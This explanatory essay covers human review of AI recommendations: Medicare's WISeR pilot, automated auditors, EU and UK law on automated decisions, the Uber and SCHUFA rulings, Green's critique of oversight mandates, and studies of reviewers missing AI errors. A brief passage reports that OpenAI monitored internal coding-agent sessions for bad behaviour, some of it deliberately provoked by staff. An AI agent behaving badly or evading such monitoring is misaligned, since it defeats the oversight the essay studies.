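# Human review of AI judgements: approval, audit records and the limits of automated auditors

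## AI advisers, AI auditors and the person who approves

In human review of AI judgements, an AI system reads a case file and proposes an answer, and an employee checks the answer and accepts or rejects it. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use this kind of review for decisions that affect someone's money, health or rights. In some organisations, a second AI system then checks the result for mistakes that the first system or the employee missed.

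The first system is an *AI adviser*, which recommends a decision to the person or organisation that makes it. People most often encounter AI advisers when they borrow money. A credit model calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and a loan officer or a bank's rule then uses the score to determine whether the applicant gets an offer. A newer example comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Since January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has been testing a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Private contractors use AI tools and clinicians to judge whether Medicare should cover certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine.

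An *automated auditor* is an AI system that checks the output or records of another system, or of people, and flags problems. British financial advisers can now buy one that reads their client files. A compliance specialist at the insurer BareRock, writing in the trade outlet Financial Reporter, says such tools find missing meeting notes, reports with the wrong client's name and template fields that were never filled in. The specialist would have them check every file for completeness and leave people to judge whether the advice suited the client. BareRock has an interest in the subject, because it gives better terms to firms with regular independent review. Other auditors read the logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran one over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions in five months,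 and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human teams. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

An auditor's flag is itself an AI judgement, so somebody has to accept or dismiss that too.

### One judgement, from request to audit

WISeR is a useful case to follow because CMS has published the procedure in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) and a lawsuit has brought to light records of how the procedure was carried out in its first months.

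The process begins when a doctor's office sends a request and the supporting medical records by fax, post or online portal. The contractor then checks that the patient, the doctor and the treatment fall under the pilot. Papers can go missing at this stage, and the contractor may refuse a request for technical errors alone. Facts can also be recorded wrongly. The BareRock columnist describes an AI note-taker that recorded a client as having suicidal thoughts after the client half-joked about going to Dignitas, the Swiss assisted-dying organisation, rather than into care. The human adviser had understood the joke. If such an error isn't corrected, anyone who later reads the file or runs a model over it starts from false information.

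The contractor's software and staff then compare the request with Medicare's coverage criteria and make a recommendation. The software may misread a record or produce an answer in a case its designers never planned for. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that a system will hand such cases over to a person, since many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits. In Ohio, the recommendations for a time involved no judgement. About a month before the launch, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. This detail comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Cohen (2026) describes them in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization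 Experiment*.

A clinician must confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria before the contractor may refuse it. CMS requires this for refusals but not for approvals, presumably because a wrong approval costs Medicare money while a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. One danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Another is that the clinician works for a company that earns a share of the savings from refusals. CMS addresses this second danger in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A contractor gets nothing for a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal, bears the cost of unlimited resubmissions, and loses pay for inaccurate or late work. However, EFF found in the released records that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%.

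The contractor then issues the decision. A refusal letter must give detailed reasons and tell the doctor how to resubmit the request or ask to speak with a reviewing clinician. In early 2026 this step failed in several states. Hanson quotes CMS letters to the contractors in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. According to these letters, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three, and the Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that the faults were technical and did not affect the clinical review. If so, the company had made decisions without telling the patients and doctors concerned.

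The *audit record* is the stored evidence of what the system received and produced, what the reviewer saw, and who decided what and when. A contractor that reviews a claim before payment must send its review log to the regional Medicare contractor for this purpose. A log can still lack the necessary detail. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, claims that most US health plans can produce an entry showing that someone looked at a case, but that far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood that day. Knight writes for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor, and doesn't say how many plans fall into either group.

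The final stage is the audit. CMS says it regularly checks the contractors' decisions against Medicare's criteria, and patients and doctors can appeal. When CMS took corrective action against Virtix, the Washington contractor, its findings concerned operational performance, including missed deadlines, and not the accuracy of the AI tools, as the law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out. An auditor can find late decisions in a log, but has to reread the medical record to tell whether a refusal was wrong. CMS also questioned Virtix's "denial patterns", and EFF reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, but the number of refusals doesn't show how many of those requests met the criteria.

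### Before, during and after the act

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's customary names for the different points at which a person can enter this chain. Someone *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. Someone *on the loop* watches the system work and interrupts it when something looks wrong. Someone *over the loop* sets the objectives and reviews overall performance afterwards.

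Requiring a person to approve each decision in advance gives the tightest control but is the slowest method, and under a heavy caseload reviewers start approving cases without checking them. Supervising the system as it runs keeps most of the speed but relies on sustained attention, which people are bad at. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to take over when needed, was watching a television show. Reviewing decisions afterwards works at any volume, but by then any harm to the individual has already happened.

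Companies combine AI advisers, AI auditors and human approval. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT firm Cognizant, explained in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that a person must sign off on the transactions some of its AI agents initiate, for legal, regulatory or ethical reasons. As trust in the agents grows, Cognizant moves towards involving people only in exceptional cases, sometimes with one agent checking another's work and calling in a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human approval of every action in a long agent task impossible by construction. That seems right for single actions, but a transaction is a much larger unit, and people can approve transactions. OpenAI's monitor of coding agents reviews sessions after they end, though a faster version could eventually check actions before they happen.

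A review may come before one act but after another. A doctor in a WISeR state may skip the advance request, treat the patient and send the bill. The contractor then reviews the claim after the treatment but before Medicare pays, so the review can no longer keep the patient from care, and the doctor bears the financial risk.

### Seeing an output and ratifying it

At any of these moments, a person can have the output on the screen without deciding anything. Knight describes this in claims handling, where an AI system queues thousands of recommendations a day, each with a confidence score and a suggested action. Reviewers study the hardest cases, glance over the rest and approve the batch, and the system stores a name and a timestamp.

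*Ratification* is a person's approval that turns an AI judgement into a decision for which someone answers. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to explain why it was right, which takes more than having seen it. Administrative law has an old version of this idea. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that discusses legal scholarship, cites *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it, and objects to people who merely gather data for "more authoritative machines". Arizona's insurance law similarly requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before an insurer refuses it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

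EDPS adopts four conditions for effective review from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, the freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the job. The third condition was missing in Poland's employment offices, where from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Client advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients based on mismatched income data, failed the fourth condition. Staff could in principle have stopped a notice, but management set targets for volume and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

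Both are cases of *nominal review*, in which a review is recorded but the reviewer cannot, or does not, change the outcome. No one can identify it from the signature, because a careful reviewer who agrees with the adviser leaves the same name and timestamp as a careless one.

### What the review is for

Organisations often add a reviewer without deciding what the reviewer should achieve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and carrying accountability. Four purposes matter most for the approval of AI judgements, and an approval step can serve one while failing another.

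People usually think of human approval as a way to catch errors. Placing responsibility is a separate purpose with a separate history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that the duty to prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, and the duty to authorise consequential actions from the debate over autonomous weapons. A signature can place responsibility without catching any errors. A 2023 lawsuit alleged that the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim it rejected with the help of an algorithm, according to *Lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth used AI to wrongfully deny claims* in Becker's ASC Review. Cigna described the algorithm as a simple tool to speed up payments to physicians. If the allegation is true, reviewers had no time to find mistakes, no matter who signed the refusals.

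Having a human reviewer also doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell who is responsible. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. Yet the head of the Oklahoma contractor suggested to Think Global Health that CMS had authority over refusals, and an anonymous engineer told the same outlet that CMS employees make the final determinations. CMS and the contractors can therefore each hold the other responsible. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that a promise of human oversight lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and then avoid accountability for the harm. That risk is real, but it is more an objection to vague assignments of responsibility than to review itself.

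Giving reasons to the person affected is another separate task. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints of blank or incomplete decision letters. A clinician may read the file carefully and reach the right answer, but a patient who receives a blank letter is given no reasons that they could contest. A clear and courteous letter can also accompany a wrong refusal.

An organisation can also learn about its AI system from human review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a faulty AI reading and reports the pattern to the people who oversee the whole system. Only correcting the reading would help that patient but leave the fault in place for later patients.

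### A benefits office

The calculations from here on use an invented benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month. For each claim, an AI adviser recommends granting or refusing the benefit, and a caseworker must approve the recommendation before it takes effect. The adviser is wrong in 4% of claims, or 400 a month. A recommendation is wrong if it differs from what the office's rules, correctly applied to the full facts, require. Some of the 400 wrong recommendations are to refuse people who qualify, and others are to pay people who do not.

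The *base rate* is the share of all cases that the adviser gets wrong, here 4%. It depends on the adviser and its caseload, not on who checks the judgements.

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer or an auditor detects, in this case the share of the 400 that the caseworker or an automated auditor notices. An *override* is any departure from the recommendation, right or wrong. A caseworker who notices a wrong recommendation should override it, but overriding a correct one creates an error, so a high number of overrides does not prove that the review is good.

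The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that an auditor flags as wrong. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are mistaken, which, unlike the false-alarm rate, depends on the base rate of errors. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate should be reported together, because a useless auditor can score perfectly on either one. It can catch all 400 errors by flagging every claim, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

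The office's base rate is known. A real office would have to estimate its own by taking a random sample of claims, including ones that nobody had questioned, and deciding them again from the original documents.

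## What the law requires of a human reviewer, and who answers for the decision

When a caseworker at the benefits office approves a refusal, it can be unclear whether the caseworker or the software decided the claim. The difference matters under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing a benefit does. It doesn't apply if a human genuinely took part in the decision. If nobody did, the organisation may leave the decision to software only where a law authorises it, a contract with the person makes it necessary, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

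Having an employee click "approve" on every case does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated under guidelines that European regulators finalised in 2018. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has since tried to explain what this means in practice. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), its consultation draft, notes that the few existing court precedents don't make the task easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the AP tells reviewers in the final version to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. A caseworker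 who reads only what the AI adviser read would not meet this standard, because a claim can be decided wrongly when a document is missing from the file.

### When a score counts as the decision

One of the few precedents is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

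The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

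The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The bank might have to give an explanation but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court didn't specify how closely a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the court's conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The case also involved three parties, while the benefits office runs its own AI adviser and can explain the result itself. It is therefore uncertain how far SCHUFA applies to a recommendation that stays inside one organisation.

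Suppose a court did apply it to the office and asked how often caseworkers follow the adviser. Caseworkers who judged every case correctly would override the 400 wrong recommendations and follow the other 9,600, so they would agree with the adviser 96% of the time. The rate would be 100% if they never opened a file. Either figure could count as "almost all cases", so the agreement rate is little evidence of whether anyone exercised judgement, and a court would have to look at what the reviewers did.

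### The Uber drivers

Four drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and two members of its risk team then had to agree before the company removed anyone. A court in Amsterdam accepted this arrangement in 2021. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the ruling, the judge reasoned that there had been human intervention because two employees made the final decision.

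In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. However, WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and based its decision on that conversation. A commentary from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023), written by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

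The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, an account by a law firm, the interview made it sufficiently plausible to the court that a human had really intervened. Unlike the signatures of two employees who looked at the same flag, an interview can bring out facts that the software never had, and it gives the company something concrete to show a judge.

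The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions to the three drivers and rejected its argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a further ruling in October 2023 imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to comply.

In August 2026, the AP fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, in a case that began with complaints from French drivers. According to the AP, no human had taken part in the deactivations at issue. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, worked with the AP on the case. Its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) says that Uber's systems blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports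 that the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has appealed. The company denies that it automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026).

The AP's deputy chair said that a human being should have "looked at" these decisions first. Taken literally, that is a lower standard than the appeal court applied in 2023, when employees had apparently looked at every case, and lower than the AP's own guidance. PPC Land notes that under the 2025 draft, reviewers should have real authority to overrule the algorithm and should use that authority when a case calls for it.

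The appeal court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision covers only decisions made solely by automated means. A claimant whose caseworker reviewed the file properly may therefore have no right under the GDPR to learn how the AI adviser reached its recommendation, even if the caseworker relied on it heavily. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers that of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for such information although the decision was not fully automated. When he wrote, the draft of the EU's AI Act contained no right to an explanation, but Article 86 of the final Act provides one for decisions based on many kinds of high-risk system.

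Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal would also make clear that an organisation can automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, tentatively expects agreement on the package in the first half of 2027, so the existing text still applies.

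### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires anyone who uses a *high-risk* system to assign people to oversee it. Assigning them does not remove the user's other duties under the Act, whereas genuine human review takes a decision outside the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether someone is entitled to essential benefits, so the office's AI adviser would be one.

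Article 14 deals with the design of the system and mainly concerns the *provider*, the company that develops it. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
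- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the office bought its adviser from a vendor, the vendor would have to provide a working override, and the office would have to make sure that caseworkers knew how and when to use it and were free to do so.

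The clause on automation bias requires only a system that lets overseers remain aware of the bias. An office could comply with an on-screen warning and a training course, and would not have to measure whether caseworkers then rely on the adviser any less.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately check and confirm it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border agencies are among the main users of the technology. The Uber case is a warning that two reviewers may not be enough, since Uber also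 required two employees to agree. Requiring separate checks should help, provided that the second person examines the images and doesn't just confirm the first person's answer.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them a few days before that date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July and its entry into force as 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that there are now two starting dates:

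- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the same dates. The office's adviser is in the group that starts in December 2027. Until then, a claimant in the EU who doubts that anyone reviewed their case must rely mostly on the GDPR and national law.

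### Rules in Arizona, the UK, Oregon and Singapore

Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is much narrower than either European law. It applies when a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance approval because it considers the treatment medically unnecessary. The insurer's medical director must review each such refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether software, a nurse or an outside contractor. As in WISeR, the duty applies only to refusals. The word "solely" causes the same problem as in Article 22, because a director who glances at the chart and then follows the software has arguably relied on something besides the software.

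The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement, a test that previously came from guidance.

*Human review*, from the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, gives the most practical account of what such involvement takes. The ICO expects organisations to choose suitably qualified reviewers, train them, give them a manageable caseload and make them independent enough to influence senior decisions. Organisations should also log each override and the reasons for it. The ICO treats reviewers as a possible source of error too, and wants organisations to be able to reverse decisions if, for example, there is "one rogue human reviewer".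 It also suggests an optional test, in which organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input makes any difference.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page form for state agencies, treats review as sufficient when a responsible person confirms that an output is correct and suitable, and is willing to take responsibility for it. In the form's example of a low-risk use, the reviewer skims the output, checks the facts that would do harm if wrong, and should then be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me". For repetitive work such as reading text from scanned documents, checking a sample may be enough. Agencies keep a review log only if they consider it appropriate, and an existing step such as signing a document or closing a ticket is often enough. Higher-risk uses need more detailed requirements, which the form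 leaves to the agency to work out.

That may be reasonable for an internal memo, but it would be a poor model for decisions on benefits, because the reviewer is asked to accept the blame on a form that doesn't specify how much time they should have, what training they need or what happens if they disagree with the system.

Singapore places more of the responsibility on a firm's leadership. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks, published principles in 2018 under which a bank needs approval from an appropriate internal authority before it uses AI in decisions. The bank must also give customers a way to ask about such decisions, appeal against them and request a review. In November 2025 MAS proposed broader guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. These would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing that risk. They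 list human oversight as one of several controls, alongside testing, monitoring and data management. The strength of each control would depend on how much harm the system could do.

### What a reviewer needs

Together, these rules and rulings describe a reviewer who has information, competence, authority, time and reasons to give, but they do not treat the five equally.

Almost all of them mention information, but it can mean different things. Article 14 of the AI Act is about understanding the system and its output, while the Dutch guidance is about the case, including facts the system did not use. A caseworker needs both. Knowing that the system often misreads irregular income helps only if the caseworker can also see the payslips, and a full file is less useful to someone who doesn't know where the system tends to fail.

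Competence is the easiest to put into a rule, since an organisation can check a licence or a training certificate. Authority is harder to specify. Every rule that mentions it requires the power to change the outcome, but that formal power can be useless in practice, as it was in Poland's employment offices. The UK regulator's demand for independence addresses this problem more directly because it covers reporting lines, which determine who can punish a reviewer for disagreeing.

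Time gets the least attention, although the rest achieve little without it. Article 26 of the AI Act mentions "support" but does not set a caseload, and a quick review would satisfy Arizona's statute if the judgement was independent. The UK regulator asks for a manageable caseload but gives no number. The likely reason is cost. At the benefits office, each minute of review per claim adds 10,000 minutes a month, or about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Ten minutes per claim would take about ten full-time caseworkers. A law that set a minimum review time would remove much of the saving that led the office to buy an AI adviser.

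A claimant needs reasons to appeal a decision, while an organisation needs them to check its reviewers. The UK regulator's override log serves the organisation. It may also give reviewers an incentive to approve, because they must explain every override but not every approval.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

All these rules assume that a suitable person in suitable conditions can oversee an algorithm. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others insist that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm, and others demand that human involvement be meaningful. His argument against all of them runs roughly as follows:

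1. Oversight policies protect the public only if people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and override it in the right cases.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable, so governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have to reject or fix.
4. When such a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say.

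Green concludes that the mandates give a false sense of security and should no longer be the main way of regulating government algorithms.

The claim that people are poor overseers rests on experiments and field studies of how they use algorithmic advice, and these studies vary widely by task and setting. Green adds that the usual remedies do not solve the problem. A ban on solely automated decisions still allows superficial human involvement. Giving officials discretion lets them override correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, sometimes in a biased way. He also finds little evidence that training and explanations, which might seem to make oversight meaningful, make people good at it.

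Oversight can be worth having even if it is unreliable. Suppose the caseworkers at the benefits office catch only 10% of the adviser's mistakes. They still correct 40 wrong recommendations a month. Their review reduces total errors as long as they wrongly change fewer than 40 of the 9,600 correct recommendations, or about 0.4%. A careful office might stay within that narrow margin.

This reply works if the office would have used the same adviser anyway, but Green's point about legitimacy is that it might not have. Suppose caseworkers made 200 errors a month when they decided every claim themselves, and the office bought the adviser only because it could promise that a human would check each recommendation. If the adviser makes 400 errors a month and caseworkers catch 40, claimants now face 360, even if caseworkers never overturn a correct recommendation. Review reduced the adviser's errors,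 but claimants still face 160 more errors a month than before the office adopted it.

Much therefore depends on whether promises of oversight change what governments buy. This is harder to test than whether people catch errors, because no one can observe what an agency would have done without the promise. One case that fits is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The judge's discretion helped make a secret formula acceptable in court. But if lawmakers dropped the requirement for human review, some agencies would probably keep their algorithms and dismiss the reviewers. Green's argument supports removing the requirement only if something better replaces it.

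### The moral crumple zone

Green's last premise, about blame, draws on an idea from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system that failed. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

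Elish's examples come from older kinds of automation. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a control room light went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The operators believed the valve had closed, but it had not, and early accounts blamed them for the accident. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, and the plane crashed. Public discussion focused on their mistakes more than on a design that gave them little practice at manual flying and then required them to take over when it was most difficult.

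The fatal crash of Uber's test car in 2018 is a more recent example. US safety investigators faulted the distracted safety driver, and also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

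The driver did something wrong. The idea of a crumple zone is that an operator can be at fault for looking away and still carry far more of the blame than their share of control would justify.

A caseworker who approves hundreds of recommendations a week is in a similar position. They didn't choose the adviser, set the caseload or decide which documents to scan. But if a wrong refusal leads to an eviction, their name is on the file. A signed statement like Oregon's makes it easier to find someone to blame, but doesn't give that person more control.

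### Who should answer

The law mostly holds organisations responsible. Under the GDPR, the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used, must be able to show that it complies. In the Uber cases, the drivers sued the company and the regulator fined it, while the employees in Kraków faced no claim. The AI Act likewise puts its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. A reviewer is therefore more likely to become a crumple zone inside the organisation, through discipline and dismissal, or in the press.

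There is still a good case for making a named person responsible. When responsibility belongs only to an institution, everyone in it can assume that somebody else checked. The same problem exists in WISeR between CMS and its contractors. A claimant who wants reasons also needs to be able to ask someone who knows the case. Personal responsibility can help a reviewer resist pressure from an insurer, because a medical director whose licence is at stake has a better reason to do so than an anonymous employee. Crootof, Kaminski and Price's list of roles suggests that a reviewer who is mediocre at finding errors may still be useful for explaining a decision or treating the claimant with respect. That weakens Green's argument somewhat, because he judges oversight mainly by whether it corrects the algorithm.

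These benefits depend on matching responsibility to control. A caseworker can fairly answer for whether they read the file and why they agreed with the adviser. The manager who bought the adviser and set the caseload, not the caseworker, can fairly answer for an error rate of 4% or a caseload that allows 30 seconds per claim. Singapore comes closest to this among the regimes above, because MAS, in separate guidelines, expects financial institutions to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. Under this approach, the benefits office would name a caseworker for each decision and a manager for the conditions in which caseworkers decide.

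Green would go further and move the main safeguard away from the individual reviewer. He proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. First, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for that kind of decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to produce evidence that the oversight works. Second, the public could examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would reverse the burden of proof, since critics currently have to show that a system already in use does harm.

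The AI Act contains something similar but weaker. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before first using them, and to describe their arrangements for human oversight. Deployers do not have to show that those arrangements catch errors, and the Act does not give the public a vote.

Green's proposal concerns government, so it would not have helped Uber's drivers or SCHUFA's loan applicants. Elected bodies may also approve a bad system because it saves money or because the people it harms are unpopular; Australia's government defended Robodebt for years. Approval covers the system as it was on that day, but vendors later update their models and caseloads grow. Someone also has to look at each case to notice that a claimant's payslip is missing, which can't be done in advance. Institutional oversight therefore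 works better as a check on human review than as a substitute for it.

The most useful part of Green's rule is probably its requirement for evidence. Before buying the adviser, the benefits office would have to run a trial with its own caseworkers, at the caseload it planned to give them, and report how many wrong recommendations they caught and how many correct ones they wrongly changed. A written statement that a trained caseworker approves every recommendation would not be enough.

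## How often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes

Researchers test how well people oversee AI by giving professionals recommendations, some of which are wrong, and counting how many of the mistakes they catch. Most of these experiments involve doctors, because many medical cases have an agreed right answer. The share of errors that reviewers catch ranges from one in five to more than half.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

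In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with an AI recommendation. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited the recommendations by hand so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

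Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants could only be right by rejecting it. They therefore caught 58% of the AI's mistakes in that block, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is meant to make people think about a case before the AI's answer can influence them. It didn't help. In the last block, the people who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that judging first lowers scores.

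In the group that judged first, unaided answers stayed about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so many people must have let errors through by dropping a right answer. They also became less confident in their unaided answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

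The trial has several limits. Eighteen participants were students, and nobody could examine a patient or see other clinical information. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra warning sign, so it is unclear how much the mismatch affected the result. Real systems seldom go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, though a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

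For the benefits office, the first block is the most worrying. The AI was right 90% of the time, but people using it were right only 81% of the time. Even if they accepted the one wrong recommendation every time, they must have rejected nearly 10% of the correct ones. Caseworkers who did the same would overturn about 910 of the adviser's 9,600 correct recommendations, though there are only 400 errors to catch. Caseworkers can look up a rule or ring the claimant, so they should do better than someone listening for a murmur. But review can make the results worse, even when the reviewer is a professional and catches some mistakes.

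### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Training reviewers might help them catch more of an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

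Independent doctors, who didn't know which group they were marking, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. On the single most likely diagnosis, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1% respectively.

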